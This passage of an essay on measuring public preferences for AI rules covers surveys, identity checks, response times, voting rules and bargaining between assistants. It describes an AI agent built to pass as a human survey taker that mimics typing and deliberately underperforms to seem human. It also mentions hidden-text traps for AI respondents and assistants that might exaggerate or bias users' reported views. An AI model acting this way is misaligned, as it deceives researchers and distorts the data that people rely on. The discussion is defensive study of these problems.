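| The wearer controls when the glasses process and capture | 9% → 3% | 73% → 86% | 10% → 2% |
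| There are no rules on using the glasses in public | 48% → 65% | 36% → 24% | 8% → 0% |

On the second proposal, support and opposition both rose because most undecided people made up their minds, and the average rating hardly changed. On the last proposal, support fell by a third, so some people must have changed their minds. A developer that relied on the first survey would have overestimated how many people wanted no rules.

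The results show less about how strongly people feel. Participants worried that glasses that are always watching would invade other people's privacy, but some said the feature could help people with disabilities understand their surroundings without having to keep granting permission. A blind person might gain far more from it than most opponents would lose, yet she counts as only one of the 16 per cent in favour. A developer who had heard this argument could offer the feature as an accessibility setting and survey blind people about it separately.

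Discussion can also reveal conditions for people's support that a question about support or opposition would miss. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another forum that month, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if, for instance, the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

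### Whether the respondents are people

Many online surveys recruit from panels of people who have signed up to answer questions for money. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could pose as a panel member. The agent received an invented age, education, income and home state, and remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent. It could also imitate human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing mistakes.

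The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood also gave it tasks that are easy for an AI model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7 per cent of them, as a person might. Completing a survey cost about 5 cents, while a typical survey paid $1.50.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls late in the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents. Asking about intensity could make a survey even easier to manipulate. If 510 people favour a rule and 490 oppose it, an operator needs 21 fake opponents to reverse the headcount. If the developer instead adds up ratings from −10 to 10, and the real respondents all answer +1 or −1, the total is +20. Three fake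 ratings of −10 would make it negative.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than going undetected in a well-managed panel. An agent in such a panel would need a believable account history and would have to get past checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. Westwood's main tests don't address this, because he generated most of the answers directly instead of sending the agent through survey pages. Rothschild and colleagues have a stake in the question, since one of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and Rothschild used to advise it.

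The measurements so far mostly support them. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, researchers recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected AI agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses from Amazon's MTurk and in at most 1 per cent elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of these researchers also work for Prolific.

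In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, which showed them which tests real people often fail. They kept the five most effective, including one that looked for unnatural typing and others that hid instructions for AI agents in transparent text. In the in-person group, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five, compared with 6 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 41 per cent on MTurk. The Prolific figure was 12 people out of 200, and the difference from the in-person group could be due to chance. Some of those who failed may have been real people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

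The tests caught every agent built by experts who didn't know what the tests were. One expert who did know built an agent that the researchers never detected, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider such agents a poor way to make money, but someone trying to change an AI model's rules isn't doing it for the survey fee. Twenty-one responses from this agent would cost about $131, although that person would also need 21 accounts that the panel had accepted and selected.

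Cheating is also likely to get cheaper. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that freely available agents increase the incentive to cheat, so today's low rates of cheating are a poor guide to future rates.

### Whether the answers are their own

A real person can also ask a chatbot what to answer. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked some Prolific workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11 per cent said yes. Others reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, so nobody had to admit individually to using AI. Some of these workers saw a list that included a statement about using AI, and the rest saw the list without it. If the average count were 1.50 without the statement and 1.64 with it, about 14 per cent would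 have used AI, which is the estimate this method produced.

The researchers then compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the same users' records of 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies. Although 68 per cent of them had used ChatGPT on at least one study, they had used it for only 1 per cent of submissions, and 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the submissions made with ChatGPT. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because most participants also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could be lower among workers who rarely use ChatGPT.

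About 55 per cent of the assisted submissions included AI-supplied answers about attitudes, preferences or other personal matters. In a typical survey of 1,000 people, AI would therefore have supplied such answers for five or six people. That is too few to matter much except in a close vote or when ratings can be extreme. AI assistance also affects ratings and multiple-choice answers, since 53 per cent of the assisted submissions involved a fixed set of choices, a rating or an exact answer.

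The share may be much higher for open questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This is a loose upper estimate, because people copy text for many reasons. Still, a developer that uses written explanations to judge how strongly people feel should worry more about those explanations than about the ratings.

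People currently have little reason to avoid using AI. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions prohibited AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends asking respondents whether they used AI, which worked surprisingly well in its experiments. The question should distinguish between kinds of help, because someone who asks an assistant to translate a question is still giving her own opinion, while someone who asks it to choose a rating may not be.

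A developer could also randomly assign 200 of its 1,000 respondents to answer under supervision, without an AI assistant. A difference of more than about eight percentage points between the two groups would then be unlikely to arise by chance. But AI might not be the cause, since people may also answer differently when someone is watching.

### Checking identity

Vote budgets and surveys both depend on preventing duplicate identities. One method is to use a government's digital identity system:

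1. The respondent proves who she is to a government service once, usually with a passport or identity card.
2. When she opens the survey, it asks her to log in through that service.
3. The service confirms that she is a real person and sends the survey a code that belongs only to her.
4. The survey rejects any second response with the same code.

Organisers can also recruit people in person or by post, by drawing addresses at random and sending an interviewer or a letter with a single-use code. An operator who wanted 1,000 fake places would have to intercept 1,000 letters. Westwood thinks surveys that sample from addresses are probably immune to his kind of attack.

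A third method uses personhood credentials, which let people prove that they are real without giving their names. *Personhood credentials* (2024) divides the process into enrolment and use. One way to build such a system works like this:

1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person to whom it hasn't already given a credential. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) lists possible methods, including scanning her palms, irises or fingerprints, or analysing her connections to other people.
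2. The issuer gives her a digital credential linked to a secret number on her phone.
3. When she opens a survey, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is mathematical evidence that she holds a valid credential, and it doesn't reveal which one.
4. Her phone also sends a code calculated as H(secret number, survey name), where H is a function that is practically impossible to reverse.

A credential always produces the same code for a given survey, so the organiser can spot a second response. It produces a different code for each survey, so organisers can't combine their records to track a respondent. But if an organiser accepts credentials from three issuers that don't coordinate, one person could get a credential from each and answer three times. People could also sell or lend their credentials.

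Each method has a cost in privacy and excludes some people:

| Method | Privacy | People it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Government digital identity | The government may learn which surveys a person answers, and the organiser may learn her name | People without documents or in countries without such a system |
| Visit or letter to a random address | The organiser knows where she lives | Homeless people and people who keep their address off official registers |
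| Personhood credential | The issuer may hold her documents or a scan of her body, which she can't change if someone steals it | People who have no suitable phone, can't reach an issuer or refuse a scan |

For questions about private individuals, the third method reveals the least to the developer. But a woman hiding from her former husband may not trust any issuer with a scan of her eyes, and the other two methods ask for her name or address. The developer could let a refuge confirm that she is a real person and is answering only once, without revealing her identity.

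None of these checks shows who chose the answers. Westwood points out that confirming somebody's identity at the start of a survey can't guarantee that a human completes it. The checks also don't measure how strongly respondents feel. If two people verify their identities and rate a rule −10, the checks show only that each is one real person, even if one of them barely cares about the rule and lets an assistant enter the rating.

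## Inferring intensity from behaviour and from reports by AI assistants

A developer that doubts a rating of −10 can look at what the person does. A user who cancels her subscription over a new rule probably cares a lot about it. If she stays, the developer learns much less, because she may have just as much at stake but depend on the model for her job. A woman hiding from her former husband may have no subscription to cancel.

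Prices can also reveal how strongly people hold a preference. If a developer charged an extra $3 a month for a version that never remembers conversations, everyone who chose it would be giving up $3 a month for privacy. Even if an assistant made the choice, its user would still pay. As with a fee for commenting, $3 is a smaller sacrifice for richer users. Changing a default setting is weaker evidence because it takes only a few seconds. It may have shown some interest when people had to find the right menu themselves, but an assistant that can operate the app could go through every setting for its user.

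### Response time

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy impressions of two options until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. The balance moves faster when the preference is stronger, and the threshold is higher for more cautious people.

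Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version of this model that leads to a simple formula. Count each choice of the first option as +1 and each choice of the second as −1. If the threshold is 1, then

strength of preference = average choice / average time

The table shows what this model predicts for someone who takes 10 seconds on average when she is indifferent:

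| Strength of preference | Chooses the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 7.6 seconds |
| 2 | 98% | 4.8 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds |

The choices in the last two rows are almost the same, but the response time falls by nearly half. Response times can therefore distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones, which choices alone hardly do.

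Response times can also reveal preferences between options a person never compared. If a child picks vanilla over liquorice in one second and vanilla over lemon in three, she probably likes lemon more than liquorice. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how to draw such conclusions without assuming a particular distribution for the randomness in people's choices.

For collective alignment, the developer needs the average preference of many people who differ. Suppose 100 people are deciding whether a model should answer questions about private individuals. The 51 supporters have a preference of strength 2 and take 4.8 seconds on average to choose, while the 49 objectors have a preference of strength 10 and take 1 second. Dividing the whole group's average choice by its average time gives roughly zero, because the choices nearly cancel out and the average time no longer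 shows that the objectors decided faster.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each choice according to its response time. In the example, their formula gives a choice made in 1 second a weight of 9, one made in 5 seconds a weight of 1, and one made in 20 seconds almost none. The objectors' choices get an average weight of about 10 and the supporters' about 2, so the estimate is 0.51 × 2 − 0.49 × 10 = −3.88, which correctly favours refusing. They prove that this works even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. The developer can estimate the threshold from how often very fast answers occur.

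The proof assumes that everybody has the same threshold. When preferences are strong, someone who is half as cautious takes about half as long to answer, so she appears to care twice as much. Someone who takes longer because she is reading in a second language would appear to care less than she does. Comparing people requires a common unit, which the shared threshold provides, but the evidence doesn't establish that people have the same threshold.

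Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They scored how closely its estimate matched the average of the participants' individual preferences, with 1 meaning that the two point in exactly the same direction. Their method reached about 0.998, a small improvement over using choices alone, which levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. The individual preferences also came from choices, so the test doesn't show that people who chose faster had more at stake.

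The evidence from training reward models is mixed. Sawarni and colleagues found that adding response times made a model of people's preferences between images more accurate, but they had simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used real response times as well as simulated ones. Its method ranks choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to separate the responses' scores more widely when the choice was faster. With simulated times, it matched ordinary training using 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

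Real response times were a poor measure of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this was because the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which made the recorded times longer. Measuring preference strength by agreement among four workers instead raised the score on a standard test by 3 percentage points. Using workers' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

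Kaufmann and colleagues ranked response times only within each worker's answers, so that workers who are naturally slow didn't distort the results. But this removes any evidence that one worker cares more than another. Another problem is that an obvious spelling mistake is quick to spot, so people may correct it as fast as they reject dangerous medical advice.

Response times aren't evidence of a user's preferences when an assistant answers for her, since they depend on the software and the internet connection. The assistant could also delay its answer by any amount. Even without an assistant, people who learned that fast answers count more could click faster, since answering quickly, unlike queuing, doesn't use up anything scarce.

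### A small costly button

Other behaviour can be misleading because people don't always do what they think is best for them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She deliberately chooses whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long she continues. A music service that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer.

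She can teach the service what she wants by refusing the singer's songs, but this means giving up some enjoyment now. If calm music is worth 10 units to her and the singer 8, one refusal costs her 8 units, and each later recommendation of calm music gains her 2. In Shirali's model, she refuses only if she looks far enough ahead:

horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

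Here the horizon is 10 / (10 − 8), or 5 recommendations. If she looks less far ahead, she keeps listening to the singer.

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and brings no direct benefit. The user can press it to show that she doesn't want the singer, even if she still listens to some of the songs. If the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music, she can accept almost half of the singer's songs and still discourage the service from recommending them. With a button that takes 1 unit of effort to press, she gives up about 5 units now instead of 8, and the horizon falls to 3.5 recommendations. If pressing the button took 4 units of effort, it wouldn't help her.

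This result is theoretical and assumes that the service can work out users' strategies. It applies best to personal settings, where a fan of the singer has no reason to press the button and lose songs he enjoys. The horizon gets shorter as the button gets easier to press, so the effort doesn't seem to be what makes the message believable. With a rule that affects everyone, however, a supporter and an objector would both want to press a button that moved the rule their way, and their assistants could press it for them.

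### Interviews by AI assistants

An assistant could also ask its user directly, for example whether she would rather the model gave out her old address once or refused to suggest medicine doses for a month. It could then vary the number of months until she found the choice difficult. A dozen such questions could place several AI behaviours on one scale, and the assistant could send the developer the full set of intensities. Answering them would take her a few minutes, far less time than studying a ballot.

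General interviews don't seem to provide enough information to infer how strongly people hold their preferences. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI model interview 46 adults about ten areas of their lives and psychology. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model tried to predict their answers.

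| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Follow-up questions tailored to the participant did no better than fixed ones. Su and colleagues had another model examine the interviews, and for 85 per cent of the wrong predictions it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did help the model guess participants' personality types, so they seem to have contained information about what people were like but not about how they would settle a particular conflict.

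This doesn't rule out an assistant that asks about the AI behaviours themselves. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements after seeing their earlier votes. Su and colleagues cite a study that used two-hour interviews to predict people's survey answers, and the predictions were accurate relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. Predictions probably work best when the earlier questions resemble the new ones. But these studies all tested which answer a person would give, and predicting how much she has at stake is harder.

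People's stated preferences aren't always consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between AI responses after three days and preferred the same response only 68 per cent of the time. They were less consistent when they had first called a response "slightly better" rather than "much better". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers don't reflect any underlying preference. An assistant should be able to report that its user has no view, but *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically fail to recognise when someone's stated preferences don't settle what to do. If many assistants filled such gaps with the same guess, the developer would see a consensus that didn't exist.

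Assistants also know some users much better than others. They would represent a subscriber with two years of saved conversations more accurately than someone who avoids leaving any record. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) warns that unequal access to personal data makes political representation by AI harder, and concludes that language models aren't ready for full deployment in systems that attempt it.

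Letting an assistant choose for someone can also change the preferences that reach the developer. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's new choices with choices that AI agents made for them. Agents without personal information made different people's choices more alike. Personalised agents made people more distinct, but made each person's own choices less varied. For example, if a woman objects to seven out of ten jokes about religion, a personalised agent might object to all ten, and the developer would overestimate how firmly she holds her view. The study mainly compared choices made entirely by people with choices made entirely by agents, so it doesn't show whether help with drafting shifts the views of people who can still edit the result.

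### Why a loyal assistant would exaggerate

Even an assistant that understands its user perfectly may have a reason to misreport the user's preferences. Suppose a developer averages ratings from two users, Ana and Ben, and has its model answer questions about private individuals if the average is above zero. Ana would lose 6 units if the model answered, and Ben would gain 2.

| Who exaggerates | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Average | Result |
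|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −6 | +2 | −2 | Refuse |
| Ben's assistant | −6 | +10 | +2 | Answer |
| Both assistants | −10 | +10 | 0 | Coin toss |

Refusing is the utilitarian choice, but Ben's assistant serves him better by exaggerating. Ana's assistant then has to exaggerate too. The developer would receive the same two extreme ratings if Ana had only 1 unit at stake.

People can exaggerate how strongly they feel without help, but many won't bother or will feel uncomfortable about it. An assistant could exaggerate on every question and write a convincing explanation for each rating. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* says that misreporting isn't yet a major problem for chatbots but will probably become one as AI makes more consequential decisions.

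Developers could train assistants to refuse to exaggerate, but Ben could still lie to his own assistant. Immorlica and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a user misstates her preferences to compensate for the aims built into her AI agent. If Ben knows that his assistant reduces every rating by 3 points, he can give it a rating 3 points higher than his true one.

### Strategyproof rules

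A strategyproof rule, such as taking the median rating, would remove the reason to exaggerate. If a third user, Carla, would gain 1 unit from answering, the honest ratings are −6, +1 and +2. The median is +1, so the model answers. Ana can't change this by claiming −10, and Ben has no reason to claim +10. But the users lose 3 units in total, because the median doesn't reflect how much Ana would lose.

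Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest labeler can almost completely ruin the results of an existing method that trains AI models on comparisons by adding up estimated preferences. In their example, a labeler who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that nobody cares about.

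They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit, or 1 per cent with 100 labelers. This is because such a method must either always follow one particular labeler or choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, everyone else disagrees with that labeler, or both options are nearly worthless.

Their own method avoids this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. It estimates every labeler's preferences and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that labelers can gain little by lying if each of them makes enough varied comparisons. Under further restrictions, its results approach the best possible as the numbers of labelers and comparisons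 grow. But a median is close to an average only when preferences are fairly balanced around the middle, and Ana's aren't.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines another strategyproof rule, random dictatorship, in which the developer picks a person at random and follows her preferences. Lying can't help her, because her report matters only if she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. The paper's results assume linear preferences, meaning that a person's benefit from a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as how private or detailed it is.

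The developer could build the lottery into a single model. In the original example of the 100 people, answering questions about private individuals benefits each of the 51 supporters by 1 unit and harms each of the 49 objectors by 5. With the lottery, the model would answer these questions 51 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, it would always answer, which would leave the group 245 − 51 = 194 units worse off than the utilitarian choice of refusing. The lottery would leave the group about 99 units worse off than refusing, on average.

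Under linear preferences, random dictatorship is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting separately on each question is too, if an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely. Both rules use only which side each person prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss from random dictatorship can be unlimited when a small group cares a great deal and a large majority mildly disagrees. In four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, AI responses and trolley problems, the loss was limited because preferences didn't follow this pattern. Preferences on questions about private individuals may well follow it.

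They also describe protecting intense minorities by maximising total benefit while setting a floor on how badly anyone can do. For example, nobody could be worse off than with a model that chose responses at random. In a dataset of 2,387 people's preferences between AI responses, floors like this protected the people who had lost most but lowered the average. Multiplying all of a person's ratings by ten wouldn't change whether she was below the random-choice floor, but it would give her more weight in the total. She might also gain protection by inventing a dislike.

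Another approach is to train a system to find good voting or payment rules from data. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that such rules can appear strategyproof because testing missed the most profitable lie. Assistants acting for millions of users could then search for that lie more thoroughly than the developer did.

### Rewards for accurate reports

A scoring rule pays people according to how well their reports match something the developer can check. The developer might ask each assistant for the probability p that its user would give up $10 for a month of extra privacy. It would then offer this choice to one user in 20, and pay that user

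$10 × (1 − (p − result)²)

where the result is 1 if she chooses privacy and 0 if she keeps the money. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns $7.90 on average and reporting 1 earns $7.00. Exaggerating therefore costs her 90 cents if the developer checks, or 4.5 cents on average across all users. She might happily pay that for more influence over the rule.

The developer could raise the reward or check more often, but the method would still measure willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. It also works only for choices that the developer can offer to one person at a time. A woman who wants the model to refuse everybody's questions about her can't show this by changing her own settings.

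Some scoring rules avoid this by comparing people's answers with one another, for instance by rewarding answers that are more common than other participants predicted. These rules are harder to trust when many participants use the same assistant, because its copies could coordinate their answers.

### Bargaining between assistants

Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, has proposed letting people's assistants bargain with one another and make real payments. Negotiations among thousands of people would normally take too long, but assistants could conduct them quickly. Researchers are already studying AI agents that negotiate, make purchases and handle financial decisions for people, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026).

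Suppose having the model answer questions about private individuals is worth $10 to each of the 51 supporters, and each of the 49 objectors would pay up to $50 to prevent it. If each objector pays $20, each supporter receives about $19 for accepting a refusal. Everyone is better off than if the model answered, and by paying, the objectors have shown that they care.

But an objector would do even better by claiming not to care and letting the other 48 pay. Making people pay for a shared rule therefore gives them an incentive to understate how much they care instead of exaggerating it. On the other side, a man with no interest in his neighbours could claim to want their addresses just to collect $19. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes for honest feedback impractical in many real applications.

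The larger objection is that wealth buys influence. A company that sells a people-finding service might offer $50,000 to keep the model answering, while a woman in hiding has $40 to spare, so her assistant could negotiate perfectly and still lose. The result also depends on the starting point, because she would be in a much stronger position if the company first had to buy her permission. Giving everyone an equal amount of special currency would reduce the advantage of wealth, but the scheme would have the same limits as a vote budget.

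### Who controls the assistant

A developer may also ask the public about rules for the AI model that people use as their assistant. Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether ChatGPT should remember past conversations by default, and ChatGPT interviewed its users and reported their ratings. OpenAI would then control the question, the interviewer and how the answers are used. As Immorlica and colleagues point out, an AI agent's aims may differ from its user's, and the user does not directly control them.

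Even a small, unintended bias could reverse the result. If users' true average rating were −0.5 and the assistant's wording raised each rating by 1 point, the average would change from opposition to support, and individual users would probably not notice.

Some assistants would have more room to influence the result than others. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an AI delegate, which repeats the preferences a user has expressed, from a trustee, which considers her broader interests. A trustee might report that a user would benefit from a feature she dislikes, using an idea of benefit that its maker had shaped. A delegate therefore seems safer for questions about the maker's own rules, even though it would pass on the user's mistakes.

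The user should at least see and approve the final ratings before her assistant sends them. She could also use an assistant from another company, but a competitor might gain from making the developer's product worse. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* calls for careful thought about open code and open data rules for such systems. Publishing the interview instructions would help outsiders look for leading questions, but it wouldn't reveal biases the assistant acquired in training.

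An outside organisation could test for bias by randomly assigning 500 users to the developer's assistant and 500 to a competitor's. If ratings from −10 to 10 had a standard deviation of 5, a difference of more than about 0.6 points between the groups' averages would be unlikely to arise by chance. A bias of 1 point in only one assistant would usually show up. If both assistants had the same bias, the test would not detect it, so the organisation should also use human interviewers for a third group.
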